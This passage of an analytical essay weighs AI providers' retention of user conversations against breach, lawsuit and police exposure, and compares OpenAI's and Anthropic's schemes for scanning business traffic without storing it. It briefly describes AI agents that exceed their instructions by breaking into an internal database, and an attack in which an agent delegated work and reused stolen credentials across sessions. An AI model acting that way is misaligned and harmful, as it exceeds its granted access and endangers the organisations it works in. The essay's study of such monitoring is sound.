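Under the rule, Anthropic limits who can read the conversations, logs each access, and deletes the data automatically after 30 days. Some organisations can also hold their own encryption keys and receive records of who had access.

Customers can also limit the rule to part of their work. A hospital could use Fable in one workspace and handle patient records in another, with an older model and zero retention. But it would then not have the best model for the work where it might want it most.

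These are sensible measures, but most of them guard against Anthropic's own staff. Automatic deletion is the main one that limits what a hacker or a court could get, and it has exceptions. Anthropic keeps conversations longer if its systems have flagged them, if they are part of a safety investigation, or if the law requires it. Its page on covered models also describes 30 days as a minimum.

### One theft takes the whole store

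A hacker who gets into a store of conversations takes everything in it, not just that day's traffic. If a firm sends 10,000 prompts a day, the provider would hold 300,000 of them at any time with 30 days of storage, and 7.3 million with two years of storage.

A hacker may also copy new prompts as they arrive. If the firm sends r prompts a day, the provider stores them for T days and the hacker has access for d days, the total loss is r × (T + d). For this firm, that gives:

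| Time the hacker has access | Nothing stored | 30 days stored | Two years stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10,000 | 310,000 | 7,310,000 |
| 10 days | 100,000 | 400,000 | 7,400,000 |
| 120 days | 1,200,000 | 1,500,000 | 8,500,000 |

If a company stores conversations for 30 days, an intruder with one day of access can take 31 days of conversations instead of one. An intruder with four months of access can take about five months of conversations instead of four, which is only a quarter more. Short storage periods therefore help most at companies that notice intruders quickly. Stored conversations can also be easier to steal, because copying live traffic usually takes skill and time, while an intruder can copy everything in a badly secured store in a few minutes.

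### A wrong flag can mean longer storage

Companies keep flagged conversations for longer than others, and some of the flags are wrong. The periods come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), along with the companies' rules for business customers:

| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged or reviewed conversations |
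|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumer accounts | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years, and classifier scores for up to 7 |
| Claude's most capable models, businesses that had zero retention | 30 days | Longer, with no stated limit |
| ChatGPT, consumer accounts | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer if security or the law requires it, with no stated limit |
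| OpenAI's API | Up to 30 days | Longer if needed to prevent harm, with no stated limit |
| Gemini, consumer accounts | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting | Up to 3 years once a human reviewer has seen them |

Anthropic normally erases a Claude chat within a month after the user deletes it. But if a classifier flags the chat, even wrongly, that alone allows Anthropic to keep it for two years. Anthropic doesn't promise to shorten that period if a reviewer finds that the flag was a mistake. It should, because it would no longer have a safety reason to keep the chat.

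Anthropic may keep classifier scores for seven years. The scores reveal less than the conversations, but a record that a named person's conversation once scored high for self-harm would still interest an employer or an insurer.

Google's longer retention period doesn't depend on suspicion, because its reviewers also read chats to improve the product. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. This protects users, but it also means Google can't delete a reviewed chat when the user deletes their history, because it no longer knows whose chat it is.

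Flagged conversations make up a small part of what a company holds. If a classifier flagged 0.05% of the firm's prompts, that would be five a day, or 3,650 over two years. For consumer accounts, though, such a collection would be unusually dangerous to lose because it would consist of the passages the classifier rated most alarming, such as threats, sexual material and talk of suicide. A blackmailer who stole it would not have to search through a million ordinary chats to find such material.

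For some business customers, OpenAI has an option between storing every prompt and storing none, which it calls Safety Retention. It can withdraw zero retention for particular models, with written notice to the customer, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk. It may then keep what its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it. It doesn't store the other prompts. For the example firm, that could mean keeping five prompts a day instead of 10,000, but OpenAI would not have the unflagged requests that might reveal a pattern.

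### Open databases and break-ins

The simplest leaks need no hacking. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz looked at the public internet addresses of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and within minutes found a database that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys to DeepSeek's systems. Anyone who opened the database could also have controlled it. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz got in touch.

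The oldest entries in DeepSeek's exposed logs dated from 6 January, so a few weeks of logs were enough for a serious leak. A 30-day retention limit would have done almost nothing to protect the company's users.

A similar mistake came to light in October 2026 at 302.ai, which gives customers access to other companies' models. The research site Cybernews found that 302.ai had left a storage folder open. The folder held 17.6 million files (22.7 terabytes), including more than 144,000 AI chat logs, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026). *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that it also held business documents. Nobody has confirmed that criminals took any of the files.

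*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes the best evidence of actual theft, an experiment by the industrial security company Dragos. From July to November 2026, the researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web address and working login keys to empty cloud accounts. Nobody else had these details, so anyone who visited the address or tried a key must have obtained the prompt.

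*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Dragos caught hackers inside three companies that run AI models for others. The earliest break-in went back to mid-July, and none of the companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case, the hackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October and started trying the planted keys in them within hours. The companies were handling real customers' requests at the same time, so the hackers almost certainly took those too.

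OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many such companies, removed three of them on 22 November. It also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 model services, some only as a precaution. By 1 December it had not named the three companies, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), so their customers can't easily check whether they were affected, though OpenRouter said it had notified everyone who might be.

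These thefts are weaker evidence against storage than they appear, because hackers who copy requests as they arrive don't need the provider to store anything. Moore, who led the research, wrote, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". Zero retention keeps a hacker from reading past conversations, but the hacker can still copy new ones as customers send them.

### Middlemen, reviewers and staff

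The Dragos experiment also caught people who already had access to the prompts. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Dragos* that resellers between the customer and the model read prompts and passed them to companies that should never have had them, even when the request carried a zero-retention flag. According to Constantin, a Chinese AI lab was among those that used the planted details.

A customer usually can't tell whether a provider has kept a promise not to store data. Planting keys in prompts is a partial test. It can prove that someone broke the promise, but not that the provider kept it, because a dishonest company could store the prompts without using the keys.

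Larger companies also let outsiders read conversations, as OpenAI does with the contractors on Project Lily. Google warns Gemini users not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. In 2019 a contractor who reviewed recordings from Google's voice assistant gave more than 1,000 of them to the Belgian broadcaster VRT. About 150 came from people who had not meant to activate the assistant. Google had removed the account names, but journalists could still trace some of the speakers from the addresses and other personal details they had said aloud. A written chat can identify someone in the same way if they describe their job, their illness and their street.

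Permanent staff are a smaller group, but they can do more damage. American prosecutors charged a former Twitter engineer with looking up data from more than 6,000 accounts for Saudi Arabia in 2015, including accounts of Saudi government critics. His job gave him access to the systems but no reason to look at those accounts. Anthropic's tamper-proof log is designed for this kind of case. It would help investigators find out who had looked and should deter others, but it can't undo a leak that has already happened.

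### Civil courts

The largest documented demands for AI conversations have come from lawsuits. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep chats that users had deleted. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the court thought that people who used ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall might be more likely to delete their chats to hide it. OpenAI had promised to erase deleted chats within 30 days. Some users were furious to learn that it had stopped, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*.

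The order requiring OpenAI to keep new chats stopped applying on 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). OpenAI said in October that it would keep storing a limited set of chats from April to September because the newspaper still demanded them. The order did not affect customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve.

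A 30-day rule takes that protection away. A court could stop the automatic deletion, and the store would then grow every day. If deletion stopped for about 134 days, as it did for OpenAI's chats, the example firm's 300,000 stored prompts would become more than 1.6 million. Anthropic's exception for legal duties covers this situation, as it must, because a company can't promise to disobey a court order.

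The publishers also wanted to read 20 million of the conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes these as a random sample of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Judge Wang refused, and on 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reported that he found she had properly weighed users' privacy against the relevance of the chats.

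The ruling is defensible because the publishers can't measure how often ChatGPT copies their articles if OpenAI chooses which chats they see. The chats were also anonymised, and lawyers who read them for a case are far more constrained than a hacker. Still, the sample contains about 140 times as many chat logs as the 302.ai leak, and most of the people whose chats it includes had nothing to do with the dispute.

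In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs of ChatGPT's answers, from before the company added a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July, the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting chat logs, Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported. So a company that deletes conversations to protect its users may later be accused of destroying evidence, and it is in a much better position if it never stored them.

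Stored conversations can also expose ordinary users, on a smaller scale. A teenager sued several social media companies over harm to his mental health, and the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). In one chat, he had asked what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. His lawyer said the messages didn't affect the outcome, but the companies' lawyers still got to read them.

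### Criminal investigations

Police and prosecutors have obtained far fewer conversations. TechSpot reported that the Washington Post found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years. The real number is probably higher, because much of the evidence in investigations never becomes public. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. That is about one in ten million of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time.

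Police also often find the chats on a suspect's phone, so they don't need to ask the company for them. Storage on the company's servers matters most when the user has deleted the chat or the police don't have the phone.

A scanner may flag one message, but a warrant can cover everything stored in the account, as it did for the father in San Francisco. People now tell assistants at least as much as they told search engines, so a similar warrant for a ChatGPT account could reveal several years of someone's worries.

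The same records can clear an innocent person, as the father's did. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer says OpenAI left out ChatGPT's replies, and a company that stored only a flag could never supply them. A company that has reported someone or closed their account therefore has good reason to keep the full conversation and show it to that person. This doesn't justify keeping everyone else's conversations in case they need to prove their innocence.

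### What safety retention adds

The strongest reply to the exposure objection is that consumer services store conversations anyway. People want their history, so OpenAI keeps a ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it. A hacker who stole ChatGPT's consumer history would get years of each victim's chats, and a 30-day safety copy of the same chats would add little to the harm. The 20 million chats in the Times case also came from ordinary consumer use. So the first step of the argument mostly fails for consumers, because the company would have kept their conversations whether it scanned them or not.

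Most consumer chats are stored anyway, so retention for safety purposes adds few conversations. The ones it adds tend to be sensitive, because people probably use temporary chats and the delete button for the things they most want to keep private. OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, though the user chose a mode that leaves nothing in their history. Google keeps temporary Gemini chats for 72 hours, partly for the same reason. Companies can keep flagged chats for years after users delete them.

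The effect is much larger for customers whose provider had promised to store nothing. For the example firm, Anthropic's rule raised the number of stored prompts from zero to 300,000. Banks and hospitals have usually promised confidentiality to their own clients. Those clients did not choose Anthropic or agree to its rule, and they may not know that their bank or hospital uses an assistant.

Whether storing data for 30 days is worth the extra risk depends on how much misuse it reveals. Anthropic has not published a count of attacks that it caught only because it had kept the data of customers who previously had zero retention. These customers are a small group of mostly well-known businesses. They seem less likely than anonymous consumer accounts to be planning attacks, though thieves do steal their keys. Many firms might accept the extra risk if storage uncovers several serious intrusions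 a year, but if it uncovers none, they bear that risk without any benefit.

Business customers protested when Anthropic required logs of their data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI presented the system it previewed in August as a way to serve its most advanced models safely without keeping customers' data. Anthropic has since begun to offer some customers its own alternative.

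## Scanning conversations the provider does not keep

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September. Both systems look for misuse across many of a business customer's conversations without the provider keeping them. Customers can store the text themselves, and the provider's software reads it there. This removes much of the danger of one large central store, but it also closely resembles the client-side scanning that the cryptographers opposed in 2021.

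### What business customers objected to

In a risk report that Axios quoted in August, Anthropic wrote that its 30-day retention rule could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not follow, and promised to keep offering zero retention. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the rule for Mythos and Fable 5.1. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributed the change to businesses that found it hard to use the best models with sensitive information.

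Anthropic says it designed the replacement with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the 100 largest American companies. Some of their objections were administrative, since a company that lets a new vendor store sensitive data may have to notify all its own customers, change its contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and audits. Others concerned human review, because many of these companies work under strict rules about who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports. The customers agreed that a person should check flags, but wanted their own staff to do it.

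These businesses did not object to monitoring itself. Companies have long watched their employees for signs of theft or leaks, and these ones wanted help watching AI agents too, as long as Anthropic's systems met their regulators' standards. Someone who uses an assistant as a diary is in a very different position. A system that satisfies a bank shows that a provider can scan conversations without keeping the text, but it is poor evidence that people in general would accept the scanning.

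### How OpenAI's system works

In the main version of Private Safety Processing, the steps are these:

1. The customer's software sends a request to OpenAI. The model has to read it to answer, and OpenAI's usual automated checks run on that one exchange.
2. OpenAI keeps no copy. The prompt and the answer stay in storage that the customer controls.
3. OpenAI's automated systems read related exchanges together. An OpenAI manager gave reporters the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another.
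4. If the systems find a risk, OpenAI receives a safety signal, a short report with a category and a severity. The customer receives the full alert.
5. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to act against the customer's account.
6. The customer investigates with its own records. If it wants to appeal, it can choose to send OpenAI the relevant text.

The exception for child abuse images still applies.

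OpenAI also planned a version that stores the text on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. Such keys are a good defence against thieves and curious employees, but the scanner still has to read the text. Usually the customer's key service unlocks files for software on an approved list and records each request. The customer can take the scanner off the list at any time, but would presumably lose access to the model.

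OpenAI said it would start the rollout in September and publish a technical white paper. By 23 November, it had added the system to its API documentation, which refers customers to a setup guide and the white paper. According to the documentation, customers do not always choose between the versions, because OpenAI can, with written notice, make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer. It then keeps that customer's content in encrypted logs on its own servers, under an option called Private Retention, and its staff may not read the logs "unless required by applicable law". For some services, OpenAI may keep only flagged content and a sample of requests.

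In August, OpenAI said its staff would have no copy of the customer's keys. So either that legal exception covers only things like child abuse images, which OpenAI handles separately, or someone other than the customer can still decrypt the logs. OpenAI leaves the details to an appendix of the white paper. Its announcement and documentation also omit the list of categories, the number of severity levels, the period over which the scanner compares requests, and the severity at which OpenAI suspends a customer.

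### How Anthropic's system works

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards follows a similar path, but the flag goes somewhere else:

1. Claude answers the request, and Anthropic's real-time classifiers check it as usual.
2. A record of the exchange, which Anthropic calls "Sealed Safety Data", goes to the customer's own cloud storage. The customer can set the encryption keys, access rules and audit log.
3. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of recent traffic. They look for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's credentials.
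4. When the systems find a worrying pattern, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers.
5. The customer's security team collects the case and investigates. It can also feed such cases into the software it already uses to track security alerts.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, adds that the system can catch agents that exceed their instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database. Nobody at Anthropic or the cloud company can read the text, and Anthropic does not train models or classifiers on it. On Amazon's Bedrock service and Google's own version of Claude, the cloud company, not Anthropic, runs the scanner.

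One attack that Anthropic documented in September shows why it wants to compare sessions. The attackers targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent assigned tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

The system was in public beta by late November, and *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported the change on 23 November. Support on Microsoft's cloud service was still pending, and businesses have to apply, with no guarantee of acceptance, according to Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*. On Bedrock, some Fable customers have temporary zero retention until 31 December 2026, after which Amazon will keep traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Amazon plans to let customers in Anthropic's programme supply the storage and the keys.

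Customers give up some features in return. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that under the new system, the API rejects large batch jobs and Anthropic's hosted agents don't run. Both require Anthropic to store data. Customers that also hold their own key lose a feature that makes the most capable models answer in a fixed format.

According to the same page, Anthropic may keep a flagged conversation for up to two years, even under zero-retention arrangements. Anthropic calls the new system a kind of zero retention, but this clause doesn't name the system. If the clause applies, a wrong flag could put the text back on Anthropic's servers, which is what customers were trying to avoid.

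Anthropic has said that flags go directly to the customer, but not whether it also receives a copy. Under its older zero-retention contracts, it keeps the results of its safety classifiers so that it can enforce its rules. Its announcement of the new system describes no appeal process. Customers might need one if Anthropic acts on the flags, and Anthropic has written that its usage policy and enforcement systems still applied to customers with temporary zero retention.

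Who should receive a flag depends on who the suspect is. If a thief is using a bank's key, or a bank employee is trying to write malware, the flag should go to the bank. But if the customer is a front company for hackers, sending it a Safety Case alerts the hackers that they have been flagged. OpenAI's system handles this better because OpenAI also gets a signal and can suspend the account. Anthropic's system relies more on real-time classifiers and on vetting applicants, which is reasonable for large banks but would work less well if Anthropic opened the system to everyone.

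### The likeness to client-side scanning

In both systems, software that the provider controls searches material that the customer holds and reports what it finds, which is also a fair description of client-side scanning. The Stack reported that customers still have to store data in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's systems can monitor it. A bank's locked storage counts as a client under the critics' 2021 definition because people intend it to be private.

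These scanners differ considerably from a phone scanner, though. They read only what the customer has already sent to the model, while a phone scanner could read things its owner had never sent to anyone. The customer also asked for the arrangement, has lawyers to read the contract and can see when the scanner opened a file. Apple's users in 2021 would have had little say beyond turning off iCloud Photos.

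Customers also can't examine the scanner the way iPhone owners could examine NeuralHash. Although customers own the files, the software and its instructions belong to the provider or its cloud partner.

With a 30-day window, the example firm's 300,000 prompts would still be stored, but in its own account, where a hacker who breaks into Anthropic can't simply copy them. A bank may guard them better than any AI company would, but a careless customer could leave the folder open, as 302.ai did. The scanner also becomes a more attractive target, because it has permission to read the recent conversations of every customer in the programme. An intruder who took it over could read many of them, though the customers' access logs might reveal the intrusion.

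### Muffett's one-bit test

Alec Muffett, a security engineer who worked on encrypted messaging at Facebook, proposed a simple test to tell harmless software from client-side scanning. In *Important Note*, a post about features that warn users of nudity or scams, he asked whether the software leaks "even one bit of data to third or fourth parties". A spell-checker that runs on the phone passes, but a scanner that sends the police a yes or no fails, even if it never sends the message.

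OpenAI's system fails this test if OpenAI counts as a third party, because OpenAI learns a category and a severity, which is more than one bit. Anthropic's system passes only if the Safety Case stays with the customer and Anthropic learns nothing about it. Anthropic has not confirmed this. On Bedrock and Google's service, the cloud company would also have to learn nothing about it.

When a user makes a request, the signal reveals less than OpenAI already knows, because OpenAI receives the whole conversation in order to answer it. A defender can therefore argue that OpenAI isn't a third party and that the signal is hardly a leak. But OpenAI promised not to keep the text, so a week later it should know nothing about the conversation, and the signal means it still knows something.

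The test is also strict about how much information the flag reveals. An event with probability p conveys log₂(1/p) bits of information. If a yes-or-no flag fires on 0.05% of prompts, the rate Anthropic measured for its weapons classifier, a prompt that does not set it off reveals less than a thousandth of a bit. A prompt that does set it off reveals about 11 bits, which is still far less than a stored copy of the conversation would reveal. The average over all prompts is about 0.006 bits. The provider learns almost nothing about most conversations and something quite specific about a few, many of which the classifier may have flagged by mistake.

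Muffett's other question, who the software works for, is more useful here. He calls features green if they serve the user directly, amber if they serve the platform without breaking end-to-end privacy, and red if they break that privacy or serve the state or a general cause such as preventing terrorism. Amber features must also leave people free to choose another service. Warning a bank that someone has stolen its key is green from the bank's point of view. Suspending accounts for hacking is closer to amber, at least while customers can use an older model or another provider. Reporting child abuse images is red by this standard, which shows that a red feature can still be worth having.

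From the point of view of the employee who typed the prompt, the scanner serves the employer and the AI company. Many people would rather have an alarming message read by a stranger at OpenAI than by their boss.

### The Carnegie principles

In 2019 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, published eight principles for judging proposals to give police access to encrypted phones. The 2021 critics used them to judge client-side scanning. The principles fit the two business systems imperfectly, because nobody is proposing to give police access, but they show which problems the new designs have fixed.

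| Principle | What it asks of a scanner | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | It reliably addresses a real problem | Unknown | Long attacks and stolen keys are real, but the companies' announcements give no count of what the systems have caught |
| Equity | It does not worsen existing disparities | Unknown | The announcements give no error rates by language or group |
| Authorization | It runs only after a proper legal process | Failed | It reads all enrolled traffic under a contract, without a warrant |
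| Specificity | Access to one person's data can't open another's | Partly met | Customers can have separate keys, but one scanner can read many stores |
| Focus | It does not weaken security for everyone else | Met | Other people's devices stay as they were, and the provider stores less |
| Limitation | Law confines it to serious and particular cases | Failed | The companies choose the targets and can change them |
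| Auditability | Searches leave a record, and the person searched eventually learns of them | Partly met | Customers can log access, but employees may never find out |
| Transparency | Outsiders have enough information to evaluate it | Failed so far | The announcements give no thresholds or error rates |

Failing the authorization principle matters less here than it would on a phone, because the principle protects a suspect from the state, and a bank that signs up has agreed to the search and wants the results. But the bank's clients have not agreed. If a lawyer at the bank pastes a client's letter into Claude, the scanner reads the letter too, and the client has no contract with Anthropic that they could have refused.

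Either company could easily change some of these verdicts by publishing the number of alerts, the share that customers confirmed and the main reasons for suspensions, which wouldn't help attackers much. Limiting what the scans target is harder, because OpenAI and Anthropic can't bind themselves with a law and usually draft the contract that names the targets. A group of large banks can negotiate over that contract, an influence ordinary users have never had. According to Help Net Security, eight members of an association of financial companies spent months working with Anthropic on what the automated review could see and when a human could look.

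The new systems do better than the 30-day rule on focus and auditability, and about the same on the rest. This is unsurprising, since their customers' complaint was about who held the text.

### Sealed hardware

Customers still have to trust the provider to run the software it describes. Confidential computing offers a technical way to check part of that promise. The chip runs a program in a sealed area of memory that the rest of the machine, including its operator, should be unable to read. Remote attestation then lets someone far away confirm which program is inside. Applied to a scanner, it would work roughly like this:

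1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip and publishes a way to check signatures made with it.
2. The provider loads the scanner, and the chip computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software. Changing a single character would change the fingerprint.
3. The program creates a fresh key pair inside the sealed area. The chip signs the fingerprint together with the public key.
4. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one the provider has published.
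5. If they match, the customer encrypts its conversations with that public key, so only the program inside the chip can open them.

The provider's staff never need to see the text. The customer can also refuse to send anything if the provider quietly installs a different scanner.

Apple has used this approach since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts each request for servers whose software appears in a public log, and sends it to no others. The servers delete the request after answering. Apple publishes the software for researchers to inspect, gives its staff no general way to log in to a running server, and has offered up to $1 million for reports of the worst flaws. Confer, a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, who co-founded the encrypted messenger Signal, applies similar ideas.

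These systems show that a company can answer a request without being able to read it. They provide little evidence about policing misuse, because they are designed to keep the contents from the company, not to report misuse to it. A sealed scanner that sent out a category and a severity would need a deliberate exception to that design, and the customer would have to inspect what the exception lets out.

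OpenAI's announcement of Private Safety Processing doesn't mention sealed hardware, but the company is clearly interested in it. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argued in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access. Tetali also said the field is still open, with difficulties such as appeals, incidents and software updates.

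Attestation requires the customer to trust the chip's manufacturer, which in Apple's case also runs the service. Physical attacks can defeat it too. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with physical access to a server could use equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract an Intel chip's signing keys and forge the proof that a customer relies on. Outsiders would have difficulty getting into a data centre, but the provider's own staff have access.

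A matching fingerprint also doesn't prove that the program is good. If the provider publishes the fingerprint without the code, customers can tell that everyone is getting the same scanner, which rules out a secret version aimed at one customer, but not what the scanner looks for. Someone has to read the code to learn that, and publishing it makes the scanner easier to evade. Independent auditors could instead inspect the code in confidence and vouch for the fingerprint.

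If a scanner follows written instructions that load as ordinary data after the chip has measured the software, the provider can replace those instructions without changing the fingerprint. A customer would see a valid proof while the scanner searched for something new. To prevent this, the provider would have to include the instructions in the measurement and publish a new fingerprint each time it changed them. Keeping up with fast-moving attackers might require several updates a week, and an auditor would have to check each one.

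Even if this worked perfectly, people would still have to decide which conversations to flag. If a government required scanning for a new category, the chip would correctly prove that the new scanner was running.

### Correcting mistakes when nobody may look

These systems take human review away from the provider. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) cites Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, who thought the design was feasible but that verification would be the hard part. In his view, zero retention moves the work of gathering evidence to the customer.

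The customer may be better than the provider at investigating ordinary mistakes, because a security officer can question the employee who wrote the prompts and a reviewer at OpenAI can't. If the example firm had five alerts a day and each took five minutes to check, its staff would spend 25 minutes a day on them. The system looks at patterns instead of single prompts, so the real number of alerts could be quite different, but a large firm could probably handle them.

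Zero retention makes it harder to settle a dispute between the customer and the provider. Suppose a hospital's research group sets off a severe biology alert and OpenAI suspends its access. The hospital can read its own records and see that the work is harmless, but OpenAI has only the alert's category and severity. To win an appeal, the hospital may have to show OpenAI confidential research or patient data, the disclosure it chose zero retention to avoid. If the law forbids that, the hospital has no good way to prove that the work is harmless. The father in San Francisco had the same difficulty, because the evidence that cleared him was in his private records.

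A provider could reduce this burden by telling the customer which exchanges caused the alert, and by accepting a redacted copy or the word of an outside expert bound to secrecy. It could also give the customer a few days to reply before suspending the account, except after the most severe alerts. OpenAI's announcement promises that customers can investigate and appeal, but it gives no deadlines and doesn't say whether the account keeps working in the meantime.

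The provider also loses its best way of measuring the scanner's accuracy. OpenAI can't calculate precision without seeing the flagged text or hearing from someone who has. It could ask customers to mark each alert right or wrong, but they would have an obvious reason to mark every alert wrong, so OpenAI would need to check a few cases with their permission. Anthropic has also promised not to train classifiers on this data, so the scanner's mistakes on it won't be used to improve the scanner unless customers volunteer examples.

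### Why consumers get neither

Axios reported that OpenAI's system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that zero retention never applied to them. Anthropic designed its system for organisations, and its list of supported products includes no consumer plan. So the people most likely to confide in an assistant have the least protection from its provider.

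There are practical reasons for this. Most people have no cloud storage account to hold the records and no security team to read an alert. They also like having their chat history on every device.

A consumer version could store the history on the user's phone and let the provider's scanner read it there. This would be almost the same as client-side scanning, except that the scanner would look for intentions instead of known pictures. A less intrusive version could keep the alert on the phone, as Muffett's green features do, and show the user a helpline or a warning. That would help someone in distress but wouldn't stop someone determined to hurt people.

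Safety signals would be particularly unsuited to reporting violence. OpenAI might learn that an account had triggered a severe alert for threats, but not the victim's name or anything the user wrote. Levy and Robinson warned about such tips. A company can suspend an account based on a signal alone and restore it later, but it can't responsibly send officers to someone's home on that basis. For threats to life, it would have to either read the conversation or not make the report.
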